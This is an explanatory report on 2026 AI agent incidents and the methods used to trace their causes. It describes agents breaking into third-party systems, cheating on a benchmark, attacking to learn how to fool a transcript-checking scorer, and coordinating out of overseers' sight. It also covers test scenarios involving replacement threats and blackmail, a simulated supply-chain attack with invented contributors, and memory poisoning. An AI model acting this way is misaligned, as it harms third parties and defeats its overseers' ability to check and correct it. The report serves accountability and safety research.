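Biased reasoning does not fully explain why Mythos 5 stood out, either. On a separate ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. But Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in only 21% of runs of the recreated exercise. Either Mythos 5 also differed in some other way, perhaps in recklessness, or the scale does not measure what mattered.

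Anthropic now says that removing some training exercises from Mythos 5 was a mistake that likely contributed to the model's misalignment. The exercises taught the model to accept failure when a task was legitimately blocked. Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without. It suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 that averaged 5.2 on the biased-reasoning scale and continued its training with a wider set of such exercises. The average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

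That experiment is better evidence of where a tendency comes from than any transcript can be. It shows that more of this training would have reduced biased reasoning, but it does not show what first produced the tendency, and Anthropic says it found no single root cause. The company still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated. The September account therefore adds the model as a cause alongside the set-up.

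Outsiders can check part of this because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found runs that its July search had missed, including a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

That agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine. Of the four incidents, this is the clearest case of an operator's error keeping an agent at work on an impossible task, though the error doesn't explain why the agent never asked whether it had permission to enter the machine.

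### What Hugging Face could tell from its own records

Unlike Anthropic's incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face came to light because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but it could not identify the model. It said the model could have been a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open one. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

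The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so neither guess was correct. Their traffic had looked like that of a criminal's agent, and only OpenAI could trace it to the test runs that produced it.

On 21 July, OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". His view is some evidence because his company was the victim, but Hugging Face could not tell from its own records what OpenAI had told the agents to do.

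### What the agents were looking for

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting one specified software flaw. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported the early explanation that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, revised that explanation. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. After reading the benchmark's published paper, they believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so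 the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

These agents kept working after they had an answer, to make their cheating look legitimate. METR's evidence for this goes beyond the reasons the agents wrote down, which can be unreliable. The agents also used an unauthorised message board to assign one another work, and most of one leading coordinator's assignments were to find ways to make a cheat pass inspection.

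In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but also wrote that most agents already had the correct flag and in many cases kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. METR therefore corrects what OpenAI emphasized more than the facts it reported.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blamed its agents' tendencies to cheat to obtain a reward, persist with seemingly impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and adopt goals from other agents. It also blamed itself for not applying the safeguards it uses for customers. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

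The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Setting an agent an impossible task is a configuration fault, while breaking into another company instead of giving up reflects a tendency of the model. The figure shows that the two occurred together, but not how much of the responsibility belongs to each.

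OpenAI also reported that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the system prompt and harness it uses for ChatGPT. If that is correct, configuration has a large effect. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The result also reassures ChatGPT's customers. METR could not repeat the test on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn that model from use.

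METR estimates that that internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. These shares don't show that the internal model was more likely to join the attack, because OpenAI may have launched agents on the two models in the same proportion. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

OpenAI attributed the tendencies to its training. Monitors found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI said that training had reinforced the cheating, and it believed the communication grew out of teaching models to work in teams. This explanation goes against OpenAI's interest, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

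The agents influenced one another, which makes it harder to separate the model's role from that of its surroundings. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board before the attack joined in, though some agents that saw the same board refused. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". That message came from the agent's environment, as a stranger's email would. But the environment consisted largely of copies of the same model, so a moderate tendency in each copy could become much stronger in the group.

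Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI says a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responding to a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of these signs. The company also says that if its monitors had been running on this test, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

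### How independent the outside review was

Outside investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They read the agents' instructions, which limited each agent to the specified flaw. Their finding supports OpenAI's claim that nobody directed the attack.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the benchmark contributed to the misconduct. The question was fair, and METR answered yes, but it directed attention to the test. How the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked were both out of scope. The review therefore checked what the agents did and what OpenAI had told them to do, but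 not OpenAI's explanation of why its model was inclined to behave this way.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in its investigation. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged that their concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

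METR argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would let outsiders test OpenAI's hundredfold reduction and its account of training.

### Does "rogue" shift the blame?

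People often call agents like these "rogue", a word that arguably shifts blame from a company to its product. An employer can distance itself from a rogue employee because he had a life and motives of his own before taking the job, but a developer chose how its model was trained. In these incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI also chose the tasks and ran the agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI wrote that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It is accurate that no operator directed the attack, but it would not have happened without decisions that people at OpenAI made.

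A developer that names a tendency in its own model is admitting some responsibility, because nobody else trained it. Anthropic's change of account supports this. It shared the fault with Irregular while it emphasised the misconfiguration, but once it examined the model, it had to explain a training decision that it alone had made.

The reply is persuasive for developers, but it doesn't apply to operators who use another company's model. MJ Rathbun's operator could have blamed the model without losing anything. Even a developer risks less by admitting fault in a model that customers don't use. OpenAI attributed the main compromise to an internal model it has since withdrawn, and Anthropic reported that its newer models behave better. Both statements may be true, but each company would also want its customers to believe them.

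"Rogue" is also imprecise about what the agents did, because it can mean either that an agent disobeyed its instructions or that it pursued a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, whereas Anthropic's prompts had not told its agents which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its incidents. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass their test, though some began working for the group at the expense of their own tasks. Legal liability does not depend on whether an agent is called rogue.

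### The claims compared

| Incident | Party and date | Claimed cause | Evidence offered | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Anthropic, July | Misconfigured internet access and a false belief that the internet was simulated | The agent's written reasoning | None when published |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning and recklessness, exposed by the misconfiguration | Replays, comparisons between models and a training experiment | Public transcript; METR review agreed |
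| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Anthropic, September | Recklessness about whether it had permission | Questions and replays with notices prohibiting access | METR review agreed |
| Internal research model's break-in | Anthropic, September | Biased reasoning after it lost its target | Replays and questions | METR review agreed |
| Early Opus 4.6's break-in | Anthropic, September | An unreachable target, a failed command to quit and disregard for possible harm | Transcript and questions | METR review agreed |
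| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, July | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | More than 17,000 recorded events | OpenAI identified its own models five days later |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, August | Four model tendencies, missing safeguards and missed warnings | Transcripts, training records and tests with customer safeguards | METR and Redwood examined instructions and conduct, but not training or safeguards |

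## Experiments that change one part at a time

The most informative evidence in Anthropic's September account came from replays in which researchers changed one thing and ran the agent again. Experimenters can do the same without waiting for an incident by building a situation where a breach might occur and running many agents in it.

For the matplotlib case, the experimenter would copy the project and have a simulated maintainer reject the agent's code in the same words every time. With this task held fixed, four parts could vary:

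- the model
- the persona file (OpenClaw's default or MJ Rathbun's)
- the autonomy settings (the agent publishes freely, or a person must approve each post)
- the instructions (nothing about the maintainer, or an order to attack him)

An ablation changes one part of the agent's setup and keeps the rest the same. A factorial design runs every combination, which means 16 for four parts with two versions each. The experimenter repeats each combination many times and compares the breach rates. The runs must not share files or accounts, because one agent's breach could then cause another's. Counting the attacks an agent drafts, as well as those it publishes, helps because an approval step can stop a post without changing what the model writes.

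### Why one replay proves little

Suppose an agent would attack the maintainer in 12% of runs. A single replay would show no attack 88% of the time, and an investigator who ran only one might wrongly conclude that somebody must have ordered the original attack. An investigator needs 24 replays to have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack, or 299 if the true rate is 1%.

A replay that does end in an attack is more useful, because it proves that this setup can produce one without anyone ordering it. It doesn't prove that nobody ordered the original attack. It also doesn't show which part mattered, because every part was in place.

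Comparing two setups takes even more runs when breaches are rare. An experimenter needs about 4,700 runs of each setup to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between breach rates of 0.5% and 1% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Fewer than 100 runs of each would be enough to tell 1% from 12%.

### A worked example with two models and two files

The following rates are invented. They show how often each of two models attacks the maintainer with each of two persona files.

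| | Default file | Combative file |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.5% | 1% |
| Model A | 1% | 12% |

An agent running model A with the combative file attacks in 12% of runs, 11.5 percentage points more than model B with the default file. The share of that increase attributed to the model rather than the file depends on which one the experimenter changes first.

| Order of changes | Credited to the file | Credited to the model |
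|---|---|---|
| File first, then model | 0.5 points | 11 points |
| Model first, then file | 11 points | 0.5 points |
| Average of the two orders | 5.75 points | 5.75 points |

The last row is the Shapley average, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It credits each part with its average contribution over every possible order, so neither part gets more credit for being changed first. But the equal split hides the fact that nearly all the attacks come from the combination. Each change alone adds half a point, and the two together add 11.5.

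The split also doesn't show which part to fix. Restoring the default file cuts the rate from 12% to 1%, and so does switching to model B. Either change alone removes 11 points, almost twice its share under the average, and making both removes only another half point. The choice therefore depends on factors other than the size of the reduction. Replacing the file is quicker, but retraining model A would also protect people when other operators write combative files.

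Model B is also an arbitrary baseline. If the experimenter had compared model A with a model C that responded to both files exactly as A does, the experimenter would attribute the whole increase to the file, even though model A would be no safer.

### The layer-attribution rule

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a simpler rule. They divide an agent into a foundational layer (architecture, memory, attention and representation), which makes conduct possible, and a modulation layer (roles, objectives, resources, other agents and rules), which shapes that conduct. If a behaviour persists when prompts, roles and constraints change, that suggests its source is in the foundational layer, roughly the model; if it changes with them, that suggests the modulation layer, roughly the model's context.

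In the invented example, an investigator who has only model A changes the file and sees attacks rise from 1% to 12%. Because the behaviour changed with the file, an investigator applying the rule would attribute the rise to context. But model B barely reacts to the same file. Reacting strongly to combative text is a disposition of model A, and the only way to see it is to change the text. An investigator who followed the rule would therefore overlook the disposition that makes model A riskier.

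Zhang and colleagues also allow that a behaviour can come from an interaction between the layers, but their rule has no step that detects one. The two-by-two design detects interactions by changing both parts and checking whether the effect of one depends on the other.

Their layers also don't match the division between model and configuration. They list the context window under foundational memory, although the scaffold and the operator's files fill it. They place reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models on people's ratings, mainly in the modulation layer, although developers use it to shape a model's dispositions. The operator may therefore be responsible for a breach traced to the foundational layer, and the developer for one traced to the modulation layer. The rule works best as a first screen, and Zhang and colleagues base it on other people's studies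 without testing it in their own experiment.

### The AI Security Institute's propensity study

In a much larger experiment of this type, AISI collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, most of them office work (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026, *Propensity Inference*). In one setting, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, the assistant can fail to send an email its user asked for. Other language models judged each run against a written description of the breach.

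The researchers varied 12 features of the situation. They called six of them strategic because an agent pursuing its own ends should care about them. These included whether the agent's goals conflict with those of the people around it, whether it faces replacement, and whether anyone will review its actions. The other six included the calendar date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to consult people.

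A full factorial design was out of the question. Multiplying the number of versions of each feature gives about 7.4 million combinations for every setting. The researchers therefore drew the features at random for each run and estimated their effects with a regression:

log odds of a breach = baseline + effect of feature 1 + … + effect of feature 12

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a breach rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Stating a goal and introducing a goal conflict each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. When either feature had a clear effect on a model in a setting, the effect went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Telling models to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling them to act independently or to consult someone, also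 had some of the largest effects.

MJ Rathbun's operator kept telling it to respond without asking. The finding on independence makes it more believable that such remarks raised the chance of an attack. However, the study varied only the wording of instructions, while the operator's remarks also removed a person's opportunity to step in.

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation the regression could explain, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most models. This share is a Shapley average, the mean of what the strategic features add to the prediction when they go in first and what they add when they go in last. The share has the same weakness as the 5.75 points, and AISI acknowledges that a different choice of features might have produced a different split.

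The study also found a configuration change whose effect depended on the model. Adding irrelevant text increased breaches by Anthropic's models and reduced them for Meta's, while Google's hardly changed. The result for any one company's models therefore did not hold for all of them.

Interactions are harder to see in the pooled results, because the regression has no terms for combinations. If it were fitted to the invented example, with equal numbers of runs in each cell, it would give an odds ratio of about 9.6 for the combative file, while the true ratios are 2 for model B and 13.5 for model A. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for every model in every setting, which shows how models differ but not whether two features reinforce each other.

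The results also depend on what counts as a breach. The Claude 4.5 models were very sensitive to goal conflict, largely because they almost never disobeyed without one in the unsent-email setting. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This was a failure to do as asked, since the user was in a hurry, but the researchers thought it might well have been benign.

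### Scenarios tuned to produce a breach

In the first versions of these settings, the models typically committed no breaches. The researchers had to change the settings until some appeared, which creates a risk they call circular analysis. Suppose an experimenter keeps rewording a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The drop may have nothing to do with the threat, because the experimenter tuned the wording to that exact version and almost any change is likely to reduce the misbehaviour. To lower this risk, the researchers tried out each revision on randomly chosen features and models. They accept that the scenarios are still less natural than ordinary use.

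Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests of 2025 are an earlier and better-known example of both the method and its difficulty. In those tests, models facing replacement resorted to blackmail, and Lynch and colleagues removed the threat and the goal conflict to see what difference each made. They also listed the adjustments they had made to bring the behaviour out. Järviniemi and colleagues built on that work and found effects in the same direction across a wider range of settings. Their results make it less likely that the effect of goal conflict came from the details of one script, but provide little evidence about how often models blackmail anyone outside a test.

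Serious breaches are so rare that experimenters have to rely on tuning. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

### The September 2026 simulation

AISI's September study kept the scenario the same and changed the model. It tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

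| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The tests took place in a closed environment with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented contributors, who first submitted harmless changes and then posted comments supporting the malicious one until the simulated reviewer approved it. Because the rates come from agents that had just been told of repeated failure, an agent starting without that summary might attack less often.

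This is a better comparison of models than the July incident, when AISI had not planned to compare them and agents left one another accounts and advice. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, Astra attacked in 14 runs and Sol in 3. If the runs were also independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006.

Even so, the models did not all receive the same messages. According to Help Net Security, Astra frequently requested permission for an attack, and an automatic reply left the decision to its own judgement. In some runs it treated that reply as approval, even after reasoning that no person was likely to have written it. Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission, so they never got the reply, which may partly explain Astra's higher rate. AISI could check by changing the automatic reply to a refusal and rerunning the test. If most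 of the attacks disappeared, the explanation would be the combination of Astra's tendency to request permission and a poorly chosen automatic reply in the configuration.

When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Unclear scope was therefore not necessary for an attack, but without a rate for the rewritten version, it is unknown how much the clarification helped.

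OpenAI's own test put the models in the opposite order. The test, which OpenAI built from what it had learned at Hugging Face, checked whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI reports that without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

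These results can all be correct. A model's tendency to exceed its limits may depend on the type of task, just as model A's tendency to attack depends on the file. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations like those in its own test, which would lower the rate there without affecting the rate of supply-chain attacks. In either case, a rate from one kind of task cannot measure a model's disposition.

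Swapping models is less informative when all of them misbehave. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat in some runs, including Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. This shared tendency could come from training methods the companies have in common or from something about the tests, and comparing models can't show which.

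### Grok's prompt changes in May and July 2025

Companies sometimes run this kind of experiment unintentionally by changing one part of a live product. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation, that someone had modified the system prompt in a way that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The pattern supports this explanation, because a standing instruction could easily make one subject suddenly come up in unrelated conversations, while a disposition from training would be unlikely to appear so abruptly.

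The explanation still doesn't put the cause entirely in the configuration, because a prompt line that orders a specific response is close to operator direction, even if nobody asked for each post. xAI is both Grok's developer and its operator here, so blaming the prompt shifted the fault within the company.

In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI again blamed instructions outside the model. This time it said that it had run ablations to find the lines responsible. Ablation is the right method and can show that the posts depended on those lines. But xAI was testing its own model, so the results cannot show whether another model would have posted antisemitic messages under the same instructions. If Grok was model A in this case, removing the lines would have stopped the posts without changing how the model reacts to such lines. xAI was also investigating itself, and it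 had an interest in finding a cause that it could quickly remove.

### Poisoned memory that looks like a trait of the model

Experimenters usually start each run with a clean memory, whereas agents in use carry memories over from earlier tasks. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that store what they learn and reuse it, and argue that past events can cause what such agents do later. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false entry, a technique called memory poisoning. Earlier experiments covered in the survey tested whether one fabricated entry could shape an agent's later plans and use of tools. Even without an attacker, experience from harmless tasks has made agents less safe in some tests, and a note that was valid in one situation can do damage when the agent applies it in another.

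Poisoned memory can easily be mistaken for a misaligned model. Suppose ten agents share a memory store, and a stranger inserts a note saying that maintainers who reject code are usually acting in bad faith. All ten become hostile to maintainers. An investigator rewrites their prompts, gives them new roles and tightens their rules, but the hostility continues. Under the layer-attribution rule, hostility that survives these changes comes from the foundational layer, so the investigator blames the model. Swapping the model might not correct the mistake, because a second model reading the same note could also turn hostile, and the investigator would then blame a fault common to all models.

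An investigator can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they reinstall the agent with an empty memory and it behaves well, they may wrongly conclude that the original incident was a fluke or the work of a person.

The experimenter therefore has to vary memory as well. The simplest test runs two models, each with the stored files from the incident and again with a clean set. If both models commit the breach with the incident files but not with the clean set, the files are a cause. If the breach occurs only when one particular model has those files, the case resembles the invented example. As with the persona file, investigators need dated versions to find out who wrote the note. Chen and colleagues warn that an investigator who inspects only the original event and the final behaviour can miss the change in between.

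### Models that recognise the test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were fake. This could also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models would each breach a rule in 12% of the runs they took to be real and in none of the runs they recognised as tests. If the first recognises 80% of the tests and the second 20%, their measured breach rates are 2.4% and 9.6%, so the second looks four times as dangerous even though the models differ only in how often they recognise a test.

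Recognising the test can also raise the breach rate. A model that thinks its targets are characters in an exercise may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, which is how Anthropic first explained its own incidents. An experimenter who knows that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

The problem also affects comparisons within a single model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that introducing a goal conflict made Claude 4.5 models more likely to remark that they were being tested, with an odds ratio of up to about 2. A change in the breach rate could therefore come from the conflict or from the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A combative persona file might also raise that suspicion.

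Measurements of recognition mostly rely on what a model writes down. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI says it counts reasoning about grading or monitoring only when the model puts it into words. Järviniemi and colleagues could check only models whose reasoning they could consistently read. Both approaches therefore miss recognition that a model doesn't write down.

Hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had named the organisation, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite efforts to prevent this. Building tests from records of real use can partly help by leaving fewer signs of a test for the model to notice.

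### What a rerun of the matplotlib agent would need

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MJ Rathbun's persona file. Much of the material for one is public, including the file, the rejected pull request and OpenClaw's defaults. The agent's memory and the name of the model that wrote the attack are missing.

Even investigators who know which model an agent used may be unable to run it, as METR found with OpenAI's withdrawn internal model. Mythos 5 still exists, but Kumari reports that Anthropic restored access only for a limited group of approved American organisations after the US government lifted its export controls in June. A later version of a model is no substitute, because the developer may have trained away the tendency being tested.

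A rerun with several likely models could still test whether this file makes an unprompted attack noticeably more common than the default does. If 300 runs with the file produced no attack, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The original attack could still have been unprompted, because MJ Rathbun was submitting code to many projects and every rejection was another chance for an attack. At 1% per rejection, an agent that received 30 rejections would have about a 26% chance of attacking at least one maintainer without being told to.

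## Tracing an agent to the account that ran it

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily. Otherwise, Scott Shambaugh would have had no standard way to find them. He could see what the agent did, and the company hosting the model could see the account, but neither could see both. According to Chocron and colleagues, investigators can already connect the two in a single serious case by combining platform records, network logs, payment trails and court orders. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them, so Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut.

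### How the protocol works

Someone with authority to make the request, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim. The protocol has four steps:

1. The authorised party places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the party can simply write to it. Otherwise the party has to predict which page, file or person the agent will reach next and plant the signal there.
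2. The party notes when the agent read the content and adds a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. The party sends the signal and the time window to each host that might be running the agent's model. The host searches the inputs of every session active in that window.
4. The host ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can then warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result on for investigation.

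Operators do not have to register anything in advance. The search takes place inside the host, so the authorised party never sees other customers' conversations. If the party guesses the agent's path wrongly, the agent never reads the signal and the search misses the agent.

Watermarks and model fingerprints identify the text that comes out of a model. They can help show which model wrote a post, but many customers may use the same model. A canary instead goes into the model and ends up in a log that the host has already linked to an account.

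### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. A long passage of ordinary text also works if it is unique within the period searched, so an investigator may not need to plant anything. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request might have worked. The agent presumably read the comment before writing its attack, so the text should have been in the logs of whichever company hosted the model at the time. Searching only the hours before the post appeared would have excluded most of the other AI tools that read the page once the story spread.

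A code that must match exactly can fail even when nobody is trying to hide. Speech recognition can transcribe it incorrectly in a phone call, and a browsing tool can strip it from a page or leave it out of a summary.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested semantic signals, which depend on meaning, style or structure rather than exact wording. For example, a caller might sound impatient and keep returning to one topic, or a web page might combine a particular subject with a particular layout. The host detects these properties with a trained classifier.

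One such property identifies nobody, since many callers are impatient. The authorised party therefore draws several properties at random from a list, keeps the choice secret and asks for sessions that show at least a set number of them. Suppose an ordinary session happens to show 6 of the 28 properties on a list. If the party draws 5, there is a 73% chance that the session shows at least one of them. The chance that it shows at least four is much smaller:

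[C(6, 4) × C(22, 1) + C(6, 5)] ÷ C(28, 5) = 336 ÷ 98,280 ≈ 0.3%

Real sessions vary, and those that show many of the listed properties are more likely to match. In the tests on hacking agents, ordinary sessions showed an average of 6.3 of 28 properties, yet 3.6% of these sessions matched at this setting.

### Detection rates and false matches

The tests covered agents that chat with people, agents that read web pages and agents that try to break into practice websites. The search found exact strings whenever they reached the model. For web pages, the main uncertainty was whether the strings would reach it. Chocron and colleagues chart eight of the 30 placements they tried. In each of those eight, the strings reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first extracted the page's content.

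Semantic signals produced more errors. The last column below applies each false-match rate to a hypothetical window containing 10,000 ordinary sessions.

| Agent | Properties planted | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Ordinary sessions matched | False matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Chat, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
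| Web, stricter | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hacking, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

Even with a detection rate of 96.4%, a host looking for one chat agent among 10,000 sessions would also get about 150 false matches, so a match picked at random would be the right one less than 1% of the time. The stricter chat setting reduces the false matches to about 20 but misses the right session about a fifth of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for people to review.

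Repeating the procedure with a new draw should help. At the first chat setting, if the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two innocent sessions would match both times, and the right session would do so 93% of the time. But the errors would probably be related, because a long, varied conversation is more likely to match by chance in both rounds.

The tests were also easier than real use in some respects. A language model generated all the chat conversations. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the ordinary ones, which may have helped the classifier find them. The hacking results at the five-property setting rest on only 28 marked sessions and 150 ordinary ones, and the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how the alternatives performed.

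Exact strings do little against an operator determined to evade them. Semantic signals mostly survived general rewording. Operators who knew which properties might be in use could reduce detection much more than general rewording did, especially in chat, but this tended to damage information their agents needed.

Searching for exact strings looks feasible, since search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions and a host can divide the work among many machines. But the largest benchmark had only 13,000 sessions, and it did not cover semantic signals, which require the host to run a classifier over every session in the window. Chocron and colleagues argue that hosts could adapt the classifiers they already use for safety monitoring.

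### What a match proves

A correct match shows that a session on a particular account received the signal, but not that the session committed the breach. An assistant summarising the same page for a reader would also have received the signal. The host therefore needs to check whether the session produced the harmful message.

Matching an agent to an account does not show that the account holder was the operator. Hundreds of employees may share a company's account, someone may have stolen the access key, or the customer may be a business that resells access to the model. In the last case, only the reseller's records can lead to the operator.

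If a stranger's text redirects an agent through prompt injection, tracing the agent still identifies the operator's account. Chocron and colleagues call that stranger the proximate cause. The account holder may also be a victim, but the host can still use the link between the agent and the account to stop the agent.

Investigators can learn much more about the cause from the prompts in the matched session. A message shortly before the matplotlib attack that read "write a post attacking him" would be strong evidence that the operator directed it, once investigators had ruled out a timed prompt or injected text. If the log contained only the rejection and the model's own plan to write about it, it would be more likely that the operator did not direct the attack.

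The host's log would not make the attribution certain, because the operator could have ordered the post from a model at another company or written it by hand, and neither would appear in that log. The log can also omit local files and what the agent's tools did.

The log would also preserve a copy of the configuration that the operator could not alter afterwards, because each model call would contain the text of SOUL.md that the model received. For MJ Rathbun, these copies could show whether the persona file the operator published was the one in use on 11 February, and roughly when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. If the model added the line through a tool, the log should also contain its request to edit the file. If the line appeared between two calls with no such request, a person, another program or a model at another host added it.

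### Where tracing fails

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no outside host has a log to search. Tracing is harder, but not impossible, when an operator uses several providers. The authorised party has to ask every likely host, and each may hold only part of the record, as would have happened with MJ Rathbun's operator.

Providers also delete logs after a time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the provider stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce misuse, but if one of those customers had an accident, an investigator would still find no record of it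 at the provider.

Longer storage and wider searches both reduce privacy. Although the requesting party sees no unrelated conversations, the host has to scan every customer's session in the window, and a false match could lead its staff to read a stranger's private messages. Chocron and colleagues want hosts to accept requests only from authorised parties, log them for audit and review each match before acting on it. They also say the number of matching properties required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

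The protocol assumes that the host searches honestly. A host that also developed the model has a conflict of interest, because the log might contain evidence that its model was at fault. The conflict is greater when the host is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Identifiers and registration

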